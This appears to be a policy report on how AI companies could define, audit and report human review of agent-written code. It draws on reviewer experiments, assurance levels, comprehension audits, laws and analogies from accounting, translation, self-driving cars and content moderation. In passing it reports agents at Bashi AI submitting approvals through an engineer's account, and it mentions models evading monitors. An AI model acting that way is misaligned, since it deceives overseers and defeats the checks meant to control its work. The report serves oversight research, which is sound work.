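The best-known evidence on overall judgements of quality comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. They agreed on 74% of papers, but would have agreed on about 61% by chance because both rejected most submissions, so kappa is about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

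The committees were choosing the best papers for a selective conference, which is different from judging whether a paper has defects. Two experts can agree on a paper's faults but disagree about how important the paper is. If a company asked reviewers whether an experiment was "good", their answers would probably be similarly inconsistent. They would probably agree more often on narrower questions, such as whether the analysis used the right data.

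### Why no level of review has a fixed catch rate

It would be convenient if a skim caught 20% of defects and a detailed audit 70%, as in the invented example of companies A and B. Companies could then report only how they reviewed their changes, and readers could estimate how many defects escaped. None of these experiments supports such fixed rates. Catch rates varied widely even within a single experiment:

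| Experiment | Reviewers | Lowest and highest share caught | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with a coding agent | 8% and 75% | The task and its defect |
| *Less is More* | 150 developers | 3% and 68% | The flaw and the instructions |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 people | 67% and 89% | Familiarity with the code |
| *The Specification as Quality Gate* | AI models | 0% and 100% | The kind of bug and the model |

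The 2009 checklist study cites older figures for the share of defects found: an average of 57% for inspections of code and design documents, and 70% for checklist reviews of design diagrams in another experiment. These figures aren't enough to support a scale of review depth. That would require comparing people randomly assigned to skim, read or audit the same changes, which none of the experiments in the table did.

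Engineers at an AI company could find a larger or smaller share of defects than the participants in these experiments did. The engineers know their own code, can run extensive tests and can question the agent that wrote the change, while most participants had small, unfamiliar programs and limited tools. But participants reviewed only a few programs and often knew they were looking for faults. An engineer who has to approve dozens of agent-written changes in a day may be more tired and less suspicious.

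Defects were also much more common in the experiments than they probably are in real work. Every program in Oertel's study had at least four faults, and in Dissanayake's study the agent's code was wrong in two thirds of the tasks. People may check less carefully after a long run of correct code. Participants in Dissanayake's study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that catch rates could fall as agents become more reliable.

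The planted faults were also probably easier to find than subtle mistakes in AI research. A company can get more relevant catch rates by planting realistic faults in its own work, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. Those rates would apply to the faults it planted and the reviewers it tested, and the company would have to measure them again when its agents or review process changed.

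## What outside auditors and the law can check

A company that tests its own reviewers still decides which results to publish and what to call "human review". To interpret a claim that engineers reviewed 90% of AI-written changes, an outsider would need the company's definition of review, the records behind the count, and evidence of what the reviewers did. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, so a few outsiders may now be able to get all three.

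### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

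OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's staff at Anthropic can presumably look up who approved a change, as an engineer there could. At OpenAI, assessors' access depends on the scope of each agreement. But nobody with access to review records has to check them, and assessors may prefer to spend their time on more alarming questions, such as whether a model tries to evade its monitors. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the companies' earlier commitments to embedded evaluators didn't include testing whether staff understand their work. Unless an assessor reports having checked a company's definition of review, or its defect records,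 readers can't assume that it did.

The existing standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, wouldn't guarantee such a check either. This voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum covers access to AI systems, data and documentation. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who created the system. An evaluator could therefore satisfy it without seeing any review records.

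Redactions are a bigger problem for counts than for definitions. A company has good reason to hide the details of a security hole it hasn't fixed, and it might argue that its defect rate is confidential too. It would find it harder to justify hiding whether "reviewed" means a recorded approval or a line-by-line reading. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that companies may withhold counts.

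### Four levels of assurance

The confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditors could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
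|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, selected documents, the company's written statements, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across teams | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
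| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, detailed logs and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

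Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for claims about safety and security, but an auditor can also apply them to the claim that engineers reviewed 90% of changes. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the review policy, interview a few key people and take the 90% largely on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor could sample changes marked as reviewed, compare them with the logs and ask the reviewers how they reviewed them. This could expose a team whose agents submitted approvals through an engineer's account, as happened at Bashi AI, but only if the sample included that team's changes. At AAL-3, the auditor could also check whether reviews became more superficial over time. AAL-4 would be worth its cost only if readers suspected the company of forging its records.

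A higher assurance level makes a company's figure more trustworthy, but not easier to compare with another company's. Companies A and B from the invented example both reported 100% review coverage, although A's engineers read changes in detail and B's only glanced at them. Both figures could pass an AAL-4 audit, because each company applied its own definition correctly. To reveal the difference, an auditor would have to apply the same definition at both companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's. METR is in a good position to apply one definition of review across companies, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

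The levels also differ in cost and readiness. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they called these estimates very uncertain.

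An audit can also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The number of daily changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose about twelvefold between May and September 2026, so an auditor who had confirmed in May that engineers read most changes would have had to check again by September.

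### Comprehension audits

Even complete records don't show whether a reviewer understood the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test this by questioning the people responsible, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

Each audit covers one "contribution", a piece of R&D work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution can include many pull requests. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. Auditors select some contributions at random and others because they are important or novel, or show signs of little human attention.

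The auditors first study the code, experimental results and decision records without telling the contributors. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to fill gaps in their understanding. For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose any answer that relies on something they learned after making the contribution, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

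Every important aspect of the work needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it, but nobody has to know everything. The standard is strictest for the design, the code's behaviour and the team's process, and looser for findings and analysis. Contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already understands.

The auditors then give one of three grades:

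- **Pass:** the contributors showed acceptable understanding of everything examined. Any small gaps lead only to optional recommendations.
- **Conditional pass:** understanding fell short in a noncritical area. The responsible manager gets a deadline for fixing this, and the auditors check the result.
- **Failure:** the contributors lacked an important concept, or showed a pattern of poor understanding in an important part of the work. The company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem.

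After repeated failures, the company would roll back the affected releases and suspend the unit's authority to release anything. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

Work can pass a comprehension audit and still contain defects. The grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement separately from failures of comprehension. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' two invented examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and still passes because it understands the part it postponed. The audit could therefore show that somebody can explain a piece of AI-written work, but it couldn't provide an escape rate.

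### How many audits it takes to find a failure

Since each audit takes days of preparation, auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many they need. If a share f of all contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f. The chance that n of them all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

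If 25% of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. The auditors would therefore have a 99.2% chance of finding at least one failure. Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%. When failures are rarer, the auditors need many more:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
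|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure in front of them. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one in 17 audits would fall from 99% to about 90%, and they would need 35 audits to get back to 99%.

Finding one failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of finding at least one. If all 17 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, because at that rate all 17 would pass about one time in twenty. Seventeen audits per quarter are enough to alert a company when 25% of its work is poorly understood, but too few to compare it precisely with a competitor.

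The calculation also applies only when auditors select contributions at random. If they pick contributions that look neglected, they will probably find failures sooner, but the share that fails will overstate the problem across the company. Bodkin and colleagues want audit programmes to report random and targeted samples separately.

### Whether two auditors would give the same grade

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two outside auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the company would spend about 150 hours. Those hours exclude training the auditors and giving them access. The pilot would not include binding pauses.

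The two auditors would grade each contribution separately before discussing it. One test of success is whether they agree at least 90% of the time, both on the grades for each of five topics and on whether there were any minor gaps.

If most grades are passes, the first target would be easy to reach by chance. Suppose each auditor fails 5% of topics at random and passes the rest. They would agree on 90.5% of topics (0.95² + 0.05²) and meet the target without any shared standard. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. This could easily happen, since Bodkin and colleagues expect that serious failures of comprehension may be too rare in a pilot to assess the method. Reporting kappa alongside raw agreement would reveal the problem. Auditors could also grade some contributions whose authors are already known not to understand them.

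Those known cases would also help with another weakness that Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was bad at finding gaps.

### Objections to comprehension audits

The most fundamental objection is that human understanding may not be necessary. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that teams should judge checks by their results. A team with few rollbacks might then see little reason to stop work that nobody can explain. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that AI review is adequate. Their reply is stronger for AI research than for an ordinary product, because research errors may never cause a rollback.

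Contributors might also cram for the meeting or secretly use AI to answer. Short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers should make this harder. Companies might blame engineers for systems that nobody could realistically understand. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore make responsibility collective and forbid companies to discipline individuals for a failed audit. Some pressure may remain, because a team whose failure delays a major release will know that its colleagues are waiting.

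The auditors' independence is harder to secure. An evaluator may depend on the company for revenue or continued access to its models, and so hesitate to fail its work. Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor. They concede that evaluators now rely mainly on voluntary cooperation from a few companies, which puts their freedom to report failures in doubt. A company that fears falling behind its competitors may also weaken the audits or abandon them.

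Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff check their work more carefully. They cite the 1996 flight experiments by Mosier and colleagues, but an audit is closer to the externally imposed accountability that made no significant difference to pilots in a 1998 study.

### What the laws require

Auditors could do more if they had a legal definition to work with. Companies' duties under recent laws mostly concern safety plans and serious incidents rather than ordinary code review.

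California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires each large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (quoted in Chan et al.). A company might mention human review in this description, but the requirement doesn't define what counts as review or require the company to publish any figures.

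New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days. These incident reports are a poor source for an escape rate because most defects never cause a serious incident. If an agent's code skipped some training files for nine days, the company would record an escaped defect under Metric #9 but probably wouldn't have to report it to the state.

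Illinois's SB 315 could eventually give outsiders more information about human review. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will reveal more about review if auditors examine review records and not only the company's safety policies.

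The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much those people have to understand. The requirement also concerns oversight of a system in use, not review of the code that went into it. Bodkin and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one of the rules leading companies to adopt more formal processes. The companies' figures still won't be comparable unless they also share definitions.

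### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

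In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies should hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards.

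Those standards would be a natural place to define human review, since code review is itself an internal control. A rule that distinguished recording an approval from reading the code would give the new auditors something to check. Just requiring people to "review" AI-written code would change little, because a company could comply by having someone glance at it.

The accord also raises the question of who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026) asks directly in *Schellman CEO*. The question is fair, even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit if accreditation were required. Schellman has certified both Anthropic and OpenAI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, audits under this standard check whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand their work. A reader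 told only that a company "passed an audit" could easily assume that the auditors checked more than they did.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited.

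### Public reports, confidential reports and industry totals

Companies could publish their review and defect figures, give them to a government or auditor in confidence, or contribute them to an industry-wide total. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of Metric #9 as moderate to high and suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with a limited group, such as auditors and key government decision-makers.

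Public reports let anyone compare a company's figures with its other statements and notice when a definition changes. But a company that expects bad headlines has a reason to choose a flattering definition or look less hard for defects. Confidential reports reduce this incentive but don't remove it, because a company may also fear the government's reaction. Chan and colleagues warn that, to avoid intervention, companies could understate how much of their R&D they have automated. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data themselves with a standard method.

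Confidential reports can also contain details that a company would not publish, such as a description of each defect and the code it affected. A regulator could use these details to reclassify several companies' defects under one definition. The public would have to trust the regulator's conclusion, but the comparison would be sounder than one based on the companies' own totals.

An industry total protects individual companies best but is the least useful for comparing them. It also combines counts made under different definitions. In the earlier example, A reported 24 escaped defects and B reported 20, for a total of 44 in 2,000 changes, although 110 had escaped. If A then adopted B's narrower definition, the total would fall by more than a third, to about 28, even though nothing had improved.

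Publishing only totals also gives companies little secrecy when few take part. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. If there are six, each can learn only the combined figure for the other five, but a company with far more defects than the rest might still stand out.

A company could publish what it counts as review, what it counts as a defect and how long it keeps looking for defects, but give the counts themselves to an auditor in confidence. Publishing the definitions would reveal little about the company's weaknesses, and outsiders could at least tell which companies' figures could be compared.

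## How other industries defined levels of review and failures

Publishing definitions would help readers most if all AI companies used the same ones, as other industries have tried to do. Accountants, software engineers and translators wrote standards for how thoroughly someone must check a piece of work, and regulators told self-driving car companies and online platforms which failures to count.

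### Compilation, review and audit of accounts

A bank that lends to a small firm has to decide how far to trust the firm's accounts. An outside accountant may have tested them against bank records, or may only have arranged the owner's figures in the usual format. Professional standards therefore separate three services by how much confidence the accountant's work should add, which is called assurance. The international standards are ISRS 4410 for compilations, ISRE 2400 for reviews of accounts, and the International Standards on Auditing for audits.

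| Service | Assurance | Main work required | What the accountant concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | None | Put the firm's own figures into the form of accounts and read them for obvious problems | Nothing |
| Review | Limited | Question managers and look for figures that don't fit together | Nothing found suggests that the accounts are materially wrong |
| Audit | Reasonable | Assess where errors or fraud are likely and test the figures against evidence | The accounts are fair in all material respects |

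Suppose a shop's sales rose by 10% while its stock doubled. In a compilation, the accountant wouldn't have to verify either figure. In a review, the accountant would ask the owner about the stock, and investigate further if the answer gave reason to suspect a serious error. An auditor would normally need evidence such as a stock count, even if the owner's answer sounded plausible.

Accountants word a review's conclusion to show readers that they did less work than in an audit. Audit and review conclusions both cover only "material" errors, those large enough to influence a reader's decisions. The standards describe reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as lower but still meaningful, without giving a catch rate for either. Brundage and colleagues use some of the same terms in the assurance levels they propose for AI audits.

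To say they audited a firm's accounts, auditors must be independent of the firm and keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand what they did. Inspectors can then check those records against the auditing standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, reported that in about 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for some part of the opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many audits that look risky. Too little evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Auditors often do less work than the standards require, even with licences and regular inspections, but inspectors could only discover this because the standards define the required work.

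### Reviews and faults in software

Software engineers already have a standard vocabulary for reviews. IEEE, an engineering association, defines five types in its standard IEEE 1028, last revised in 2008:

- **Management review:** managers check a project's progress and decide what to change.
- **Technical review:** a qualified team judges whether a product suits its intended use and meets its specifications.
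- **Walk-through:** the author usually leads colleagues through the work while they ask questions and point out possible problems.
- **Inspection:** a small team looks for faults under a trained leader who is not the author.
- **Audit:** an independent party checks the work against a standard, contract or other criteria.

For each type of review, the standard sets out who takes part, what they need before they start, the steps they follow and what they must produce. The requirements for an inspection are among the most detailed. Inspectors study the material before they meet, and the leader checks that they have prepared and records how long they spent preparing. The team lists the problems it finds but leaves the solutions to the author. It then decides whether to accept the work, have someone verify the corrections, or inspect the work again.

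An ordinary pull-request review would rarely qualify as an inspection because it usually has no trained leader or record of preparation. If one company reported inspections in this sense and another reported approvals, readers would at least know that the companies had counted different activities.

A companion standard, IEEE 1044 (2009), separates a defect, which is an imperfection in the work, from a failure, which happens when the software doesn't do what it should. In the earlier example of the agent that rewrote the code for loading training data, the faulty code is one defect, but the program fails every time it skips a file. A company that counts failures could report thousands of problems where a company that counts defects reports one.

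Under IEEE 1044, companies also record the activity in which each defect entered the work and the activity in which someone found it. A company can use these two entries to calculate how many defects got past review. But the standard's severity levels, which run from "blocking" to "inconsequential", are only examples, so two companies can both follow the standard and still disagree about which defects are severe.

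Most teams now seem to work without either standard. Lightweight reviews of pull requests have largely replaced formal inspections, which are still used mainly where failures can kill people, as in aerospace. Few respondents to the LeadDev survey worked in organisations that applied review standards consistently or tracked escaped defects. A team that makes hundreds of changes a day can't hold a meeting about each one, and it is free to call a quicker check a "review".

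### Light and full post-editing in translation

Translators began checking machine output professionally well before most programmers did. They call this work post-editing, and customers need to know how good the result will be. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign email can accept clumsy sentences, but they would be unacceptable in a published manual.

The international standard ISO 18587 (2017) defines two levels of post-editing by the intended result. Light post-editing aims only for a text that readers can understand, while full post-editing aims for one comparable to a human translation. The standard's requirements cover full post-editing, and light post-editing appears only in a non-binding annex.

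A translation agency can claim to meet the standard only if it uses post-editors with specified skills and qualifications. They can qualify with a degree in translation or a related field, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. They must compare the machine's output with the original text and correct it until it reaches the required quality.

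Defining a level of review by its result has an advantage when the machine improves. If a program translates a page almost perfectly, a careful post-editor may change only two words, and an agency that measured thoroughness by corrections would record very little work. Comments per thousand lines of code have the same weakness as a measure of review. A definition based on results, however, works only if someone can judge the result. A translation can always be compared with the original, but an AI agent's experiment may have no correct version to compare it with.

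ISO 17100 (2015), the standard for human translation, defines its steps by who does them and what they read. Translators first "check" their own work. A second person then does a "revision", comparing the translation with the original. A "review", in which someone who knows the subject reads only the translation, is optional. The standard doesn't cover post-edited machine output, so agencies can't use it to certify that work.

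These definitions settle whether the person who prompted an agent counts as its reviewer, a question whose answer changed the results in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. A translator's own check, however careful, can't count as the second person's revision. Agencies can pay an outside body to certify that they follow either standard. The certificate covers their process and staff, not the number of errors in their translations, so a customer who wants an error rate has to measure it separately.

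### Disengagements in self-driving cars

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report the miles they drove and every "disengagement". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the term mainly covered cases where the technology failed and automated driving ended, or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

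Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies. For 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple 118. Miles per disengagement was the only standardised measure of the technology that the American public had, so journalists kept using it even though the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against comparisons.

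Companies interpreted the definition differently. Nissan didn't count disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while Nvidia did, according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*. In November 2017, a Cruise car stopped on a crosswalk in San Francisco, and its test driver took over to avoid blocking pedestrians. Cruise left this out of its report because the system hadn't failed and nobody was in immediate danger. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (2018), an opinion column, lists four other takeovers that witnesses saw but Cruise didn't report. In one, the car stayed stopped behind a taco truck until the driver steered around it. Cruise could defend each omission under the rule's wording, but a company that reported such cases would have looked worse for the same driving.

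Routes also affected the disengagement rate. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on freeways, where people usually have to intervene less often. Suppose two companies each drive 50,000 miles in identical cars that disengage once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on the freeway. The company that stays in the city reports 50 disengagements. The other drives 10,000 miles in the city and 40,000 on the freeway and reports 12, so its cars look about four times as reliable.

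A company could therefore improve its disengagement rate by avoiding difficult roads. Chris Urmson, who then ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the measure might also make test drivers reluctant to switch on the automated system in difficult moments. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved and took this as a sign that its cars were improving, though it added that other data also mattered. A year later, when its rate was even lower, the company wrote that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

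Even researchers struggled to get details from California's reports on autonomous vehicles. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) spent more than three months turning the state's disengagement and crash reports into usable data for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, because some companies had submitted them by hand. Not every company described its individual disengagements. The reports also left out driving in simulations, on private roads, in other states and in commercial service. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025, but the state didn't require disengagement reports for driving under a commercial permit.

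*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator can use such records to monitor each company but not to rank companies. A fair ranking would also need the same outcome, comparable opportunities for failure, similar driving conditions and the same way of recording events. The paper cites a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with a benchmark for human drivers. That comparison was stronger than a count of crashes because it accounted for the miles driven. However, the detailed mileage came from Waymo, which has an interest in the result.

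In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with narrower measures and kept the requirement to report miles:

| New measure | What companies must report |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs a person to drive or retrieve it |
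| Hard braking | During testing, a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |

The definition of hard braking is the most precise, because a company can apply it to sensor data without asking what the driver was thinking. But braking hard can be the right response, such as when a car brakes to avoid a child, so companies also have to report where the car braked and what seemed to trigger it. The definition of a system failure leaves more room for judgement. If a test driver takes over because the car is about to make a poor decision, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

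California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the change by saying that disengagements gave no meaningful insight into safety. It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the definition in the rule's text was narrower. The DMV is phasing in parts of the new rules, and it is too early to know whether the new figures will be easier to compare.

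### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how they moderate content, including how accurate their automated systems are, but it didn't originally define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) predicted that companies would therefore choose their own measures and test data, and in the early reports they did. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine* found that TikTok based its error rate on the videos and ads it reinstated after an appeal. X reported how often it overturned suspensions, whether or not they were automated.

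Appeals are a poor substitute for checking a sample of decisions. If a platform wrongly removes 100 of 1,000 posts and only 20 of those users appeal successfully, its error rate looks like 2% when it is 10%. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that independent experts warned Facebook about this in 2019 and asked it to publish better measures for both human and automated decisions.

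The European Commission then wrote detailed templates, which the largest platforms had to use for the second half of 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) fixes many small choices that could change a count. If users send one notice about ten posts and another about one post, the platform reports two notices and eleven items. Platforms count human moderators as full-time equivalents and may list a moderator under a language only if that person reaches a set level in it. A moderator who qualifies in three languages appears under all three but only once in the total. Platforms must also explain any change in method that would have altered their earlier figures.

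For each automated system, platforms now have to report three measures:

- **accuracy:** the share of all decisions that were correct;
- **precision:** the share of removed posts that broke the rules;
- **recall:** the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed.

They need precision and recall as well as accuracy, because accuracy is almost useless when few posts break the rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. A system that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate. A system that removed 520 of the 1,000, along with 22 harmless posts, would be 99.95% accurate, with a precision of 96% and a recall of only 52%.

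Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the templates from eight large platforms and compared them with the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions. Some parts of the reports improved more than others:

| | Before the templates | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Different files and categories | A common machine-readable format, with some mistakes |
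| Error rates | Each platform's own measure | Accuracy, precision and recall from all eight |
| Automated and human decisions | Different categories, or no breakdown | Common categories that platforms still interpreted differently |
| Checks against the database | By hand, where the reports allowed it | Largely by computer |

The error rates are still hard to compare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, while Facebook reported 52% and TikTok 94%. These large differences may come partly from how platforms estimate the rule-breaking content they missed, which they need to calculate recall. The templates let each platform describe its own method. Platforms also had to break the figures down by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead.

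The templates also don't define what counts as a human decision. They have one field for measures taken solely by automated means and another for measures not taken by automated means. If software flags a post and a person confirms the removal, the decision doesn't clearly belong in either field. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but classified none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its database entries as manual, even though it had acted almost instantly. The templates require platforms to report the number of human reviewers and describe their training, but reporting the reviewers' accuracy is optional.

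The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) is more positive, describing comparing the volume of moderation decisions across platforms as easy. The files are easy to open and add up, but the totals are less certain. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained only 0.7 million. Researchers could find such gaps because the platforms had to report the same work twice, in formats that a computer could match. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks to catch formatting mistakes before publication.

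### What AI companies could adopt

An AI company could adopt several of these features without waiting for a law. Like accountants, it could tie each level of review to the work done and the records kept, so that nobody could call an approval an audit if the reviewer hadn't read the work. It could separate the author's own check from a second person's, as translators do, and record where each defect arose and where someone found it, as IEEE 1044 requires. Following the European rules on stating the unit of every count and explaining changes of method would take little effort. California's experience suggests choosing events that a computer can identify, such as rollbacks, and reporting them with the amount and type of work that produced them.

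Other features of these definitions depend on tasks that stay much the same. An auditor examines a fixed financial year under rules that change slowly, and a translator works from an original text. AI research often has no such reference, and a company's way of reviewing it can change within months. A scale that defined a thorough review by today's tools, or by the number of lines a person read, could soon be out of date. Definitions based on what the reviewer examined and what evidence they kept would probably last longer.

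Accountants can also leave difficult judgements, such as whether an error is material, to professionals who could lose their licences for signing carelessly. Code reviewers aren't licensed, so an AI company's definitions would have to leave less to individual judgement, or outsiders would have to check samples of those judgements.

Making definitions legally binding mainly helps get companies to adopt them. The EU got eight large platforms to fill in the same fields, while software teams mostly ignored IEEE's voluntary definitions. But California's definition of a disengagement was legally binding for more than a decade, and companies still counted different events. Someone also has to rule on borderline cases and correct the companies that misreport them.

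## A common set of definitions and a reporting table

Published proposals already contain parts of a convention that AI companies could share. Chan and colleagues list what to record about each output, and Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a format for marking AI-written code. Neither proposal includes a scale of review depth, an observation window or a way to settle disputes. The review levels, additional defect rules and reporting table below are untested illustrations of how companies could fill those gaps.

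### Six levels of review

A level of review is easier to check if it depends on what the reviewer did and what record they left, not on words like "careful":

| Level | What the person did | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No human look | Nothing before the company accepted the output | An acceptance with no person's review attached |
| 1. Approval only | Approved the output, with no evidence of reading it | The approval and the exact version |
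| 2. Quick glance | Opened the output and looked at part of it | A log of the files the person opened |
| 3. Full reading | Read every part | A log showing that the person opened every file, and their short note on what the output does and how it could fail |
| 4. Full reading with checks | Also reran the tests or reproduced the results, and tried at least one check of their own | The commands, data and results for the accepted version |
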